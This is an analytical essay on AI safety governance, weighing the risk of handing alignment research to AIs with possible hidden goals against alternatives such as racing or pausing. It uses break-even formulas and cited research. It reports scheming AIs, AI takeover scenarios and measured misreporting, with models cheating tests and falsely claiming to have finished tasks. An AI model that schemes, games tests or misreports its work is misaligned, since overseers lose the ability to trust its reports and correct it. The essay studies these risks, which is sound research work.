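The total risk of the handoff is *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. The handoff is the safer choice if this is less than *q*:

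*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *r* < *q*

*p* × (*h* − *r*) < *q* − *r*

*p* < (*q* − *r*) / (*h* − *r*)

The last step assumes that *h* is greater than *r*, meaning that an AI with hidden goals is more dangerous than one without. The numerator is how much safer the developer would be with an honest AI than with the alternative. The denominator is how much more dangerous the handoff becomes if the AI has hidden goals.

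In the opening example, *h* was 80 per cent and *r* was 5 per cent. The break-even probability is 13.3 per cent if the alternative is the race, which has a 15 per cent risk, and 1.3 per cent if the alternative is the pause, which has a 6 per cent risk.

The next table uses slightly more pessimistic numbers, with *h* at 90 per cent and *r* at 10 per cent, and changes only the alternative.

| Risk of the alternative | Break-even probability of hidden goals | Total risk of a handoff at that limit |
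|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 12% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 95% | None; even a known schemer is acceptable | 90% with a known schemer |

If the alternative carries a 30 per cent risk, a developer that puts the chance of hidden goals at 20 per cent could hand off without an audit. If the alternative's risk is 12 per cent, the developer would need some evidence, but the clean audit in the earlier example, which left a 2.4 per cent chance of hidden goals, would be enough. Unlike the limit of one in eight million, these limits are high enough for tests to show that they are met, but the developer has to accept a 12 or 30 per cent risk of catastrophe to use them.

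If the alternative carries a 10 per cent risk, an honest AI is no safer than the alternative, so any chance of hidden goals makes the handoff the worse choice. If the alternative were a pause with a 6 per cent risk, the formula would give a negative limit, and the developer should refuse to hand over even to an AI that it could prove was honest.

Small errors in *r* matter most when the alternative is nearly as safe as an honest AI. Suppose the alternative has a 12 per cent risk and the developer is unsure whether *r* is 9 or 11 per cent. The break-even probability is 3.7 per cent if *r* is 9 per cent, but 1.3 per cent if *r* is 11 per cent. If the alternative has a 30 per cent risk, the same two values of *r* give 26 and 24 per cent. Nobody can currently estimate *r* to within a percentage point, so a developer can't set a reliable limit when the comparison is close.

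A developer could also try to lower *h*, for instance with Clymer's automated checks. Cutting *h* from 90 to 60 per cent would raise the break-even probability from 25 to 40 per cent if the alternative has a 30 per cent risk, but only from 2.5 to 4 per cent if it has a 12 per cent risk. Clymer regards these checks as a second layer of defence and expects them to fail eventually as AIs improve. Greenblatt thinks a developer might recover from a handoff to a scheming AI if the AI is not too capable, but doesn't consider this promising.

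### Handing off to a known schemer

When the alternative has a 95 per cent risk, the formula gives a break-even probability of 106 per cent. A probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the developer could hand off even to an AI that it knew to be scheming. The total risk would be 90 per cent, 5 points lower than the alternative's.

The algebra is correct, and somebody who believed both numbers and had only these two options would be right to choose the handoff. But the case shows that a comparative limit sets no maximum on the acceptable risk. It can permit a handoff that will probably end in catastrophe, as long as the alternative is worse.

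It also shows that the decision can depend on a small difference between two large numbers that nobody knows. If a hostile AI in control would cause a catastrophe 96 per cent of the time rather than 90, the developer should refuse the known schemer. No experiment could determine which figure is right.

The developer would probably have more than two options. It could show governments and rivals the evidence that its AI was scheming, which might persuade some of them to slow down. If that halved the risk of the alternative to 47.5 per cent, the break-even probability would fall to about 47 per cent and the known schemer would be unacceptable. The developer might also go back to a weaker model, since Greenblatt expects less capable AIs to be less likely to scheme. It would therefore be a mistake to keep using the old value of *q* in the formula after such a discovery. Still, the evidence might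 arrive too late, or a rival might ignore it, in which case the original comparison would still apply.

### What an honest AI could get wrong

The break-even probability falls as *r* rises, so a developer that overestimates how well its honest AIs would perform could accept too high a probability of hidden goals. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute give reasons to worry about this, assuming for the sake of argument that the AI researchers are not scheming.

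Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe to use. The research ends with an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming. If the researchers know they have failed to find a way to align the next AI, they can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where the estimate looks convincing but is badly wrong.

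Much of the work behind such an estimate has no clear standard of success, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot release a powerful AI to see whether it attacks people, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply. They also have to combine many results that may share a fault. For example, ten papers might all suggest that the next AI is honest while relying on the same theory of how AIs behave.

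If the theory the papers share is wrong, they are all misleading for the same reason. An honest AI could miss this, even if each paper were sound on its own terms.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. *q* already includes errors in human research, so the risk of similar errors is a reason to refuse a handoff only if AI research would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI's errors would be harder to find. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes they notice. An AI might also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. It would also produce far more research,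 which would tempt people to check it quickly.

Current models already give misleading accounts of their work. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. An AI can therefore mislead people without having any long-term plan. But most such behaviour is still fairly easy to catch, and impossible tasks are unusual, so these figures are poor evidence about subtle errors in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how often such errors would lead to catastrophe.

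The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have a related objection, which Clymer's follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research*, summarizes as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people don't know how to do the research, an AI that learns from their judgements will repeat their bad ideas. Clymer would answer that developers can train the AI to revise its opinions as careful people do when they get new evidence, so that after much work it reaches conclusions its trainers did not have. That might work, but developers would have to judge how well the AI does this on questions where people have trouble judging each other's revisions.

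#### Whether errors shrink or grow

Greenblatt is more optimistic about *r*. He hopes that AIs which start out reasonably wise and well aligned will improve their own alignment and that of their successors, so that early flaws shrink. He guesses that if the handoff starts this well, the AIs have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over rivals. That would put *r* at 10 per cent or less. However, a good start requires AIs that have good judgement on questions where nobody gives them quick feedback, as well as no hidden goals.

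Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this correction is reliable. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but here the first sign of a mistake might be a hostile AI already in use. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of a fatal misjudgement about the next, the risk after five generations is 9.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the table. After ten generations it is 18 per cent, and an honest AI would be worse than an alternative with a 12 per cent risk over the same period. Nobody has run such a series, so a developer that assumes a low *r* has no direct evidence for it.

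Greenblatt also worries that a company's leaders might ignore an honest AI's advice to slow down. An obedient AI would not protect the world from such leaders. He imagines a company that would rather have a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence itself, with a 30 per cent chance of AI takeover, than a 20 per cent chance of building it with no risk of takeover.

He thinks that on the default path, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that lack the alignment, wisdom or skill for the job than from scheming. For a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. In the table's examples, either source can be the larger one. At the 2.5 per cent limit, hidden goals contribute 2.25 percentage points of the 12 per cent total, and other failures contribute 9.75. At the 25 per cent limit, hidden goals contribute 22.5 of the 30 points. A developer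 whose risk comes mostly from other failures might gain more by improving its AI's judgement than by running another audit for hidden goals.

### Dangers from outside the company

A developer that keeps people in charge of its own research still faces dangers from everyone else's AI. The outside dangers Greenblatt lists include misaligned AIs at other companies, hostile states, terrorists who misuse AI, and the spread of so much false or manipulative material that people can no longer think clearly. These dangers add to *q*, and also to *r* because they remain after a developer hands off. The break-even probability rises only if honest AIs would deal with them better than people would, for example by defending against attacks, sharing safety methods with rivals, or helping to negotiate a slowdown.

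Suppose the chance that the developer's own systems cause a catastrophe is 8 per cent if human researchers stay in charge and 5 per cent if they hand the work to honest AIs. Rivals add 22 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second. The total risk is then 30 per cent for the alternative and 10 per cent for the honest handoff, as in the table, so the developer can accept up to a 25 per cent chance of hidden goals. Without the rivals, the risks would be 8 and 5 per cent, and if *h* were still 90 per cent, the break-even probability would fall to 3.5 per cent.

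Most of the tolerance for hidden goals in this example therefore comes from counting the danger posed by rivals. Clymer's comparison leaves rivals out, so it would give a much stricter limit than Greenblatt's. A developer that uses the looser limit needs evidence that the outside danger exists and that its AIs would reduce it.

Greenblatt notes that even if a handoff is unlikely to go well, a developer might think it would go worse for the next company to reach the same stage. This is a reason to go ahead only if refusing would leave the decision to that company. If the careful developer could hold its lead for another six months while it improved its AI, it should compare handing off now with waiting.

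### Waiting as an option

Handing off now can be better than never handing off but worse than handing off later. Take the developer whose alternative has a 30 per cent risk and whose AI has a 20 per cent chance of hidden goals. If the developer hands off at once, the total risk is 26 per cent, which meets the comparative limit. Now suppose the developer first runs the audit from the earlier example, which catches 90 per cent of dishonest AIs and passes all honest ones, and uses the alternative if the AI fails.

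| Result | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI passes | 80% | 10% | 8 points |
| Dishonest AI passes | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Dishonest AI fails | 18% | 30% | 5.4 points |

The total is 15.2 per cent. The audit is worth running unless the delay adds more than 10.8 points of risk. A developer that stopped once it met the break-even probability would skip the audit and accept that extra risk unnecessarily. The break-even probability is therefore the most that a developer should tolerate, and the developer still has to look for a better option.

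Delaying the handoff uses up a limited lead, and Greenblatt asks how to divide that lead. Before the handoff, people can use the time to test and improve the AI. After it, the AIs need time to solve the remaining safety problems before a rival catches up. He would compare the value of an extra month before the handoff with that of an extra month after it. If the AIs would work very quickly, the developer should use most of its lead beforehand, but it probably won't know how quickly they would work.

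In the next example, the developer has nine months before a rival catches up. Audits and repairs gradually make hidden goals less likely, but at the end of that time the AIs have none left to deal with the rival, so *r* doubles. Never handing off has a 30 per cent risk, and *h* stays at 90 per cent.

| Date of handoff | Probability of hidden goals | Risk if the AI is honest | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
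| Now | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| In three months | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| In nine months | 8% | 20% | 25.6% |

All three handoffs are safer than never handing off, and the break-even probability for the last one, 14.3 per cent, is well above the 8 per cent chance of hidden goals. But a developer that waits nine months loses nearly all the safety it gained in the first three months.

Greenblatt would not delay much to avoid a failure that people or the AIs themselves would detect and that would do no serious harm. A developer worried mainly about such failures could let people and AIs work in parallel and see which did better.

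As a deadline approaches, the alternative usually gets riskier because people have less time to prepare. If its risk rises from 12 to 30 and then to 60 per cent while the AI stays the same, the break-even probability rises from 2.5 to 25 and then to 62.5 per cent. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of hidden goals is then unacceptable at the first stage but acceptable at the other two, even though there is no new evidence that it is safe. This is how the indifference point becomes as risky as Greenblatt warns.

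Delay can also make the alternative safer. Governments might agree on a pause, or a rival might run into trouble. Greenblatt mentions options that don't require handing off, such as enhancing human abilities, but thinks they are less likely to be available. The developer should recalculate its limit after any such change, because a limit it set when a race seemed inevitable would be too loose once a pause became possible.

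A company that puts off the handoff while it keeps training more capable models may increase its risk and also lose some of its lead over rivals. More capable models are more likely to scheme and harder to stop if they do, so *p* and *h* both rise. Greenblatt suspects companies are biased toward this choice, because a handoff sounds more frightening than a better model.

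## Objections to the comparative approach

To apply a comparative limit, a developer has to estimate *q*, the risk of catastrophe under the alternative. Several objections arise from the difficulty of doing so. The developer can run experiments on its own AI, but not on what rivals and governments would do if it refused a handoff, and its own conduct also affects what they do.

### The choice of alternative

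If a handoff again carries a 90 per cent risk with hidden goals and 10 per cent without, each extra percentage point of risk in the alternative raises the break-even probability of hidden goals by 1.25 points. This limit is about 6 per cent if the alternative carries a 15 per cent risk, and 50 per cent if it carries a 50 per cent risk. Two people could therefore agree about everything concerning the AI and still disagree about the handoff, because one of them expects less from governments and so thinks the alternative is riskier.

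Realistic alternatives may differ by even more than this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five plans, each needing less political will than the one before. Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and have ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government has one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety and aims for a quick handoff. Under Plan D, a small team does the work inside a company that mostly isn't interested, and under Plan E almost nobody makes an effort. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover reportedly run from 7 per cent for Plan A to 75 per cent for Plan E.

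Greenblatt's figures estimate the total risk of each plan, including the risk from any handoff that happens under it, so they can't be used as *q*, the risk of never handing off. A developer that did so would be comparing the risk of handing off with a figure that may already include handoff risk. With 7 per cent as *q*, it would have to refuse even an honest AI, and with 75 per cent it could accept an 81 per cent chance of hidden goals.

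This can change the limit a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that under Plan E companies hand off in four cases out of five, where the risk is 85 per cent, and never hand off in the fifth, where it is 35 per cent. The total risk is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 35 = 75 per cent, which matches Greenblatt's figure. But the risk if companies never hand off is 35 per cent, so the limit on hidden goals should be 31 per cent instead of 81.

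The risk of a pause is also hard to quantify, because it depends on how the pause ends. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A reader objected to a variant in which governments freeze AI capabilities but let chip factories keep expanding. If the freeze ended, the reader argued, developers would have far more computing power than before, and AI might improve so fast that the freeze would have done more harm than good.

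Under the comparative approach, the acceptable chance that an AI has hidden goals depends on chip policy several years after the decision to hand off. Suppose a pause is perfectly safe while it lasts but has an even chance of collapsing into a race. If the race has a 15 per cent risk, the pause has a 7.5 per cent risk, and the developer should refuse a handoff even to an honest AI. If extra chips raise the risk of the later race to 30 per cent, the pause has a 15 per cent risk, and the developer could accept a 6 per cent chance of hidden goals.

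The result can also depend on which outcomes count as bad. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs, partly because people left in charge are more likely to make terrible moral mistakes. Someone who agrees might add 20 points to *q* for futures that people run badly, which would raise the limit on the risk of hidden goals by 25 points. Someone who counts only AI takeover as a bad outcome would add nothing.

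Defenders of comparison can answer that the right decision depends on the alternative, as it did with the chair and the stepladder. That seems right, but it only helps someone who has looked for safer alternatives.

A developer has options besides continuing the race it is already in. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives an imaginary developer a choice between automating safety research, joining a long coordinated pause, and accepting its own destruction as a company. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work through four possible futures and prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to stop AI development and then stop it.

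People also have to judge each option by the same standard. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* asks opponents of an international halt whether it would be worse than what happens by default. It rules out both comparing a halt with the optimistic case in which the United States uses its whole lead to work on safety and judging the halt by a botched version. An advocate of handoffs could easily apply a double standard by comparing a well-run handoff with a botched pause.

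### A danger the developer helped create

Two companies can each follow a comparative limit correctly and still make the world more dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe would hit everyone, so both companies always face the same risk, and that this risk depends on their choices as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival hands off |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 6% | 15% |
| **Developer hands off** | 15% | 12.5% |

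If the rival hands off, the developer lowers the risk from 15 to 12.5 per cent by doing the same. If the rival waits, the developer should wait too. The companies could therefore both hand off, with a risk of 12.5 per cent, or both wait, with a risk of 6 per cent, and in either case neither could lower the risk by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

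David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risks, thinks very dangerous AI projects may pose this kind of problem. If a single project has a large enough chance of killing everyone, even its builders have a reason not to want it, but they lack assurance that other developers will hold back too.

With these numbers, a developer should hand off only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its rival will. At 78 per cent, handing off and not handing off each carry a risk of about 13 per cent. A company that announces that handoffs are inevitable makes its rival more certain that it will hand off, and the rival's preparations then seem to confirm the announcement. A company could also make its rival less certain. A reader of *AI 2040* argued that the way from Plan D to Plan A begins with collective agreement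 that there is a problem, and developers have a good deal of influence over whether the public agrees.

A developer can also make the alternative worse by racing. Redwood Research advises its imaginary company to scale up its AI capabilities aggressively until AI substantially speeds up its software research, and to put most of its safety resources into preparation. Each company that follows this advice adds to the pressure on the others. Many legal systems limit the defence of necessity for people who recklessly caused the emergency. Similarly, it may seem that a developer should get no credit for escaping a race it helped to start.

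Applying that principle here would harm other people. A surgeon who has cut an artery by mistake should still repair it, because the patient will otherwise die. Similarly, if a handoff is now the safest option, the developer's past conduct does not make refusing it any safer. That conduct is a reason to punish the developer, or to let someone else decide.

It is also a reason to distrust the developer's figures. Suppose the alternative has a 15 per cent risk, but a company that wants to go ahead puts it at 25 per cent. The highest chance of hidden goals it will accept then rises from about 6 per cent to about 19. If its AI has a 15 per cent chance of hidden goals, the company will approve the handoff and expose everyone to a 22 per cent risk, 7 points more than if it had refused. Such an error would be hard to prove, because we can observe the outcome of only one of the two choices.

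Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicts in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) that most powerful actors will start trusting AIs too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits. He also expects them to keep people in charge of decisions for too long afterwards, although he isn't confident of either prediction. If he is right about both, the world would run the risk of a takeover without getting much of the help that was supposed to justify it.

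Someone other than the developer could estimate *q*. Outsiders have less reason to exaggerate, and they may know more about governments than a company does. But they would know less about the developer's lead, and a government racing against another country has its own reasons to describe the alternative as terrible.

### No ceiling on the risk

Because a comparative limit sets no maximum risk, it can allow a handoff even to an AI known to be scheming. Kokotajlo and someone who co-wrote Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs argued about a milder case in the comments on *Types of Handoff to AIs*.

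Kokotajlo had written that, to a first approximation, people should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. The Redwood writer did not think this was a very good approximation, arguing that giving up control could very plausibly be a good idea even while there was a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. Kokotajlo replied, "Don't normalize handing off trust to untrustworthy AIs!" He added that people shouldn't treat such a handoff as reasonable merely because it will probably happen.

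He also said that the two of them did not disagree much in substance, since his post had allowed that the other options might be worse, for example if an arms race towards superintelligence were about to escalate into a world war. Both would presumably consider the handoff in that emergency. They disagree about whether to present it as an ordinary application of a sensible rule or as an exception that nobody should plan on.

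The difference could affect what a company does long before any emergency. If its policy permits a handoff to an AI with a serious chance of scheming, the staff who look for scheming know that a bad result won't necessarily stop the project, and managers have less reason to give them more time. A hospital may operate on people in the corridor after an earthquake, but it would be a worse hospital if it budgeted on the assumption that it could always do so.

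People can also get used to high estimates of risk. A researcher who has spent years arguing with colleagues who put the risk of AI takeover at 60 per cent may find 15 per cent reassuring, even though that would amount to 1.2 billion expected deaths if the takeover killed everyone. Comparing the risk with a worse one does not correct this effect and may have caused it.

The main reply, which also counts against fixed limits, is that refusing a handoff is no safer if the alternative is worse. Someone who is sure that the handoff carries a 50 per cent risk and the alternative a 60 per cent risk should accept the handoff, even if it is unpleasant to call a 50 per cent risk acceptable.

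But nobody should be sure of both numbers. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the developer has misjudged the alternative and the true risk is 15 per cent. The average risk of the alternative is then 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 15 = 48.75 per cent, slightly less than the risk of the handoff, so a fairly modest doubt about *q* is enough to reverse the decision. The developer would also have to doubt its estimate for the handoff, which could be too high, but the people who made that estimate are more likely to have been too optimistic.

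Redwood Research's essay takes the argument for accepting such risks further, suggesting that developers may sometimes lower the overall risk by letting capabilities grow past the point where they can be confident of an AI's alignment, for instance if they urgently need an AI that could slow other actors down. A developer could use the same reasoning at every later stage, because there will usually be some outside danger that a more capable AI could deal with. Without a fixed limit, the developer would have to base its decision to stop on estimates that become less reliable at each stage.

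### Small steps that add up

Krueger objects to marginal risk, the measure that several AI companies now use to justify weaker safeguards when their rivals are careless. He compares it to research that makes viruses more dangerous. If a laboratory has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, that risk does not become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless.

A strict comparative limit forbids any handoff that raises the total risk, whereas a limit on marginal risk usually permits a small increase. Krueger points out that a developer can split a large increase into small ones by moving at the same speed in shorter steps. Suppose each step may add up to one percentage point. A developer whose plans would raise the total risk from 6 to 16 per cent can't carry them out in one step, but it can do so in twenty steps of half a point. If ten companies each add one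 point a month, the total rises by ten points a month.

This can easily happen in a handoff, because a developer can remove human checks one at a time. The remedy is to compare every step with the situation before the first one. In the example, the developer would have to stop after two steps. A strict comparative limit with a fixed starting point would forbid even the first step, but only if someone could detect an increase of half a point. No one can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so in practice small steps may pass a strict limit as well.

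#### Three developers

Krueger also argued that marginal risk is larger than it sounds. With only three to ten leading developers, each one's share should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, and even that fraction of a large risk of extinction would hardly be acceptable. A reader replied with a calculation that gives a much smaller share.

The reader supposed that each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10 per cent chance of aligning it well enough that it doesn't. The first such AI determines the outcome, because if it is aligned it prevents the others from doing harm. The risk is therefore 0.9 times the chance that at least one developer builds such an AI. The reader gave the results for two and three developers, and the same formula gives the result for one.

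| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points to a risk of 86.4 per cent. Each of the three can truthfully claim this about itself, since the other two would have carried on without it. The increases they claim add up to 8.64 points, but the actual risk is 89.28 per cent. None of them counts the remaining 80.64 points, which would disappear only if all three stopped.

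Krueger accepted the correction and added a note to his argument. When several developers could each cause the same disaster, he wrote, their risks overlap. They also use similar technology, so if one system goes wrong, the others probably will too. But more developers mean more competition, which might make all of them take more risks. The reader's calculation leaves out this effect and the added difficulty of getting three companies to agree instead of two.

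Another reader objected that people who work on advanced AI justify it by their belief that they are improving the odds, not by saying that they add little risk. The same calculation can test that claim. If the third developer had a 50 per cent chance of aligning its AI instead of 10, its entry would lower the total risk from 86.4 to about 76 per cent. Even a 19 per cent chance would reduce the risk slightly, if all three developers are equally likely to finish first when they all succeed, and the same holds for any two.

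So a careful company can be right that its participation helps, even though the world still faces a 76 per cent chance of catastrophe. The claim is also easy to make, because most companies think they are at least twice as careful as their rivals. Krueger answered that he was objecting to the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, not to anyone's personal reasons. That standard lets every company continue and makes it harder to ask for the agreement that would remove the other 80 percentage points.

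Defenders of marginal reasoning may rightly reply that no company can make that agreement alone, and a developer that stopped on its own in the example would achieve very little. But a government that regulates all three companies is choosing between a risk of 89 per cent and almost none, so it has no reason to judge each company by the 2.88 points.

### Escapes that come too late

If a developer hands off today to an AI with hidden goals, people may lose control within months. Delaying the handoff might leave time for luck to prevent a catastrophe, for example through the failure of a rival's programme. A developer can easily overlook this possibility if it compares only the risks of the two plans as written.

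The developer can include such escapes in *q*. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of hidden goals, the handoff has a 26 per cent risk, and never handing off has a 30 per cent risk if the race runs its course. If there is a one-in-five chance that some lucky event cuts that 30 per cent to 10, the overall risk of never handing off is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 per cent. The handoff then has no advantage, and the limit on the chance of hidden goals falls from 25 to 20 per cent.

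Waiting may be better still if the developer can hand off later should luck not come. With the same one-in-five chance of luck during a six-month wait, the total risk is 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 10 = 22.8 per cent. This assumes that waiting does not itself add risk. If the lost time raised the risk with an honest AI from 10 to 15 per cent, the later handoff would carry a 30 per cent risk and the total would be 26 per cent, the same as handing off immediately.

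These calculations assume that people can estimate the probability of a lucky escape, but many of the surprises that matter will be ones that nobody has listed. Surprises can also be harmful. For example, a hostile state might steal the developer's most capable model during the wait. Over a much longer period, one reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* argued, people cannot be trusted with ever more destructive weapons, and a few more centuries without superintelligence might well end in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. This risk counts more heavily against a pause the longer it lasts.

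A handoff could also create new ways out of a dangerous situation. Cleo Nardo suggests in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) that AIs in charge might slow AI development within a couple of weeks, because they would be frightened by its speed and might negotiate better than people. They might also return decisions to humans, so Nardo recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place.

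A reader doubted that this would be enough, because people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own. The institutions could still exist with nobody in them able to take over from the AIs. If the AIs performed well, nobody would notice the loss, and keeping people in practice would look like a waste of money.

Nardo's escapes also depend on what the AIs want. Nardo expects that even misaligned AIs would worry about their successors, but thinks they would probably have to advance much faster to disempower people before anyone caught them. An AI with hidden goals would have no reason to return control. Counting on a handback therefore lowers the risk from an honest AI but not from a scheming one. If it cut the honest AI's risk from 10 to 8 per cent, the limit on hidden goals with a 30 per cent alternative would rise only from 25 to about 27 per cent.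 The one-in-five chance of a lucky escape before the handoff lowered that limit by five points.

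## Rules that combine a fixed ceiling with a comparison

A developer can apply a fixed limit and a comparison to the same handoff. British safety regulators similarly set an upper limit on risk and require employers to reduce risks below that limit until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Nobody seems to have worked out such a rule for handing alignment research to an AI. Most of the combinations below come from related problems, and a few are only logical possibilities.

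### Three cases

Suppose a developer refuses to hand off to any AI with more than a 5 per cent chance of hidden goals. As before, a handoff leads to catastrophe 90 per cent of the time if the AI has hidden goals and 10 per cent of the time if it does not.

| Case | Chance of hidden goals | Risk of the alternative | Risk of the handoff | Fixed limit | Comparison | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
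| A | 2% | 30% | 11.6% | Hand off | Hand off | Hand off |
| B | 20% | 30% | 26% | Refuse | Hand off | Refuse |
| C | 2% | 5% | 11.6% | Hand off | Refuse | Refuse |

In Case C, a fixed limit is too lax. The AI is well within the limit, but handing off to it more than doubles the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the extra 6.6 percentage points amount to more than 500 million expected deaths. A stricter limit on hidden goals would not help, because handing off to an AI that was certainly honest would still carry a 10 per cent risk, twice that of the alternative.

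Cases A and C involve the same AI and the same handoff, so any limit based only on the handoff gives the same result for both.

If the estimates are right, the fixed limit is too strict in Case B, because refusing the handoff leaves a 30 per cent risk instead of 26 per cent. Requiring a handoff to pass both tests corrects the mistake in Case C but not the one in Case B, because adding a condition can only forbid more handoffs.

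With these figures, the comparison is the stricter test when the alternative carries a risk below 14 per cent, and the ceiling is stricter above that. The ceiling therefore matters only when the alternative looks bad, which is when a developer most wants to go ahead and when exaggerating the alternative's risk does the most damage. Suppose that some developers report a 30 per cent risk for the alternative when the true risk is 15 per cent. If more than about 27 per cent of the developers who report 30 per cent have exaggerated in this way, refusing every handoff like Case B is safer on average than allowing every one.

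### A ceiling that no comparison can lift

A developer could keep the same rule but set the ceiling so high that it matters only in extreme cases, and use the comparison in all others. A 50 per cent ceiling on the chance of hidden goals would allow Case B, but it would forbid a handoff to a known schemer even if the alternative carried a 95 per cent risk.

Krueger's post *marginal risk is bs* comes close to this position. He argues that developers should coordinate to avoid building any AI that poses an unacceptable risk. They would still need a way to recognise an unacceptable risk, whether by a number or a description.

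Tort law has a partial precedent for ignoring what others would have done. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a hypothetical worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each one liable. However, that rule assigns blame for harm already done and does not show that a developer should choose the more dangerous of two options.

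A ceiling can be a guarantee instead of a probability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other harms are. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that today's models are too opaque to support strong guarantees.

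Nobody can guarantee that an AI is honest, but a developer could promise never to hand off to an AI it has caught scheming. An inspector could check this without having to agree with the developer on any probability. The promise would not cover an AI that conceals its goals well, and it would give the developer a reason not to look hard for scheming, so somebody else would have to decide which audits to run.

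A ceiling also raises the question of whether good performance in one respect can make up for a high risk in another. Some engineering standards allow this, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats it as unsettled for AI whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. In Case B, honest AIs might save many lives by dealing with careless rivals, and a 5 per cent ceiling doesn't take this benefit into account. A death caused by a scheming AI is as bad as one caused by a rival's mistake, so the ceiling makes sense only if developers estimate the benefits less reliably than the danger from their own AI. They probably do, since the benefits depend on how rivals and governments will behave.

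Outsiders must also be able to tell when a developer has reached its ceiling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they define the risk they tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify, and every company scored below 25 per cent.

### Calling for a review

A developer could treat the ceiling as a signal to investigate further, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company whose risk estimate crossed the threshold might have to run more evaluations, some by outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, which could then veto the project.

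Companies already use capability thresholds in a similar way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, crossing a threshold leads to closer assessment of the model, followed by a separate judgement about whether the company may release it or train it further.

In Case B, a 20 per cent chance of hidden goals would lead to an audit. If the AI passes the audit from the earlier example, that chance falls to 2.4 per cent and the AI meets both tests. If it fails, the developer refuses to use it.

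The decision is harder when every available test still leaves the chance of hidden goals at 10 per cent. The reviewers then have to decide without guidance from the ceiling. If they compare the handoff with the alternative, the rule is a comparative limit with a delay. This is still better than having a developer make the comparison alone, because the reviewers can make their own estimate of the alternative.

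A review that depends only on the chance of hidden goals would never take place in Case C, where that chance is 2 per cent, even though the handoff is a bad idea. A developer could also require a review whenever the handoff is less than 10 points safer than the alternative. This would cover Case B, where the handoff is 4 points safer, and Case C, where it is more dangerous, but not Case A, where it is 18.4 points safer. Nobody seems to have proposed this condition.

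Any fixed limit gives the developer a reason to arrive at an estimate just below it, such as 4.9 per cent when the limit is 5. The European code of practice asks for a safety margin, which should cover gains in ability after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that somebody might bypass. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often leave the margin out. A developer that halved its limit to allow for these errors would call for a review at 2.5 per cent, but would still have a reason to report an estimate just below that. Having the reviewers make the estimate would address that incentive more directly.

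### Letting an outsider choose the alternative

A regulator could decide in advance what a developer must compare its handoff with. This also seems to be only a logical possibility for handoffs, but there are related proposals for AI systems.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains why the baseline needs a definition. A company might measure its added risk against a world without current AI, a world with its competitors' systems, or a world that also includes its own systems. If it may count the systems it expects competitors to build, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

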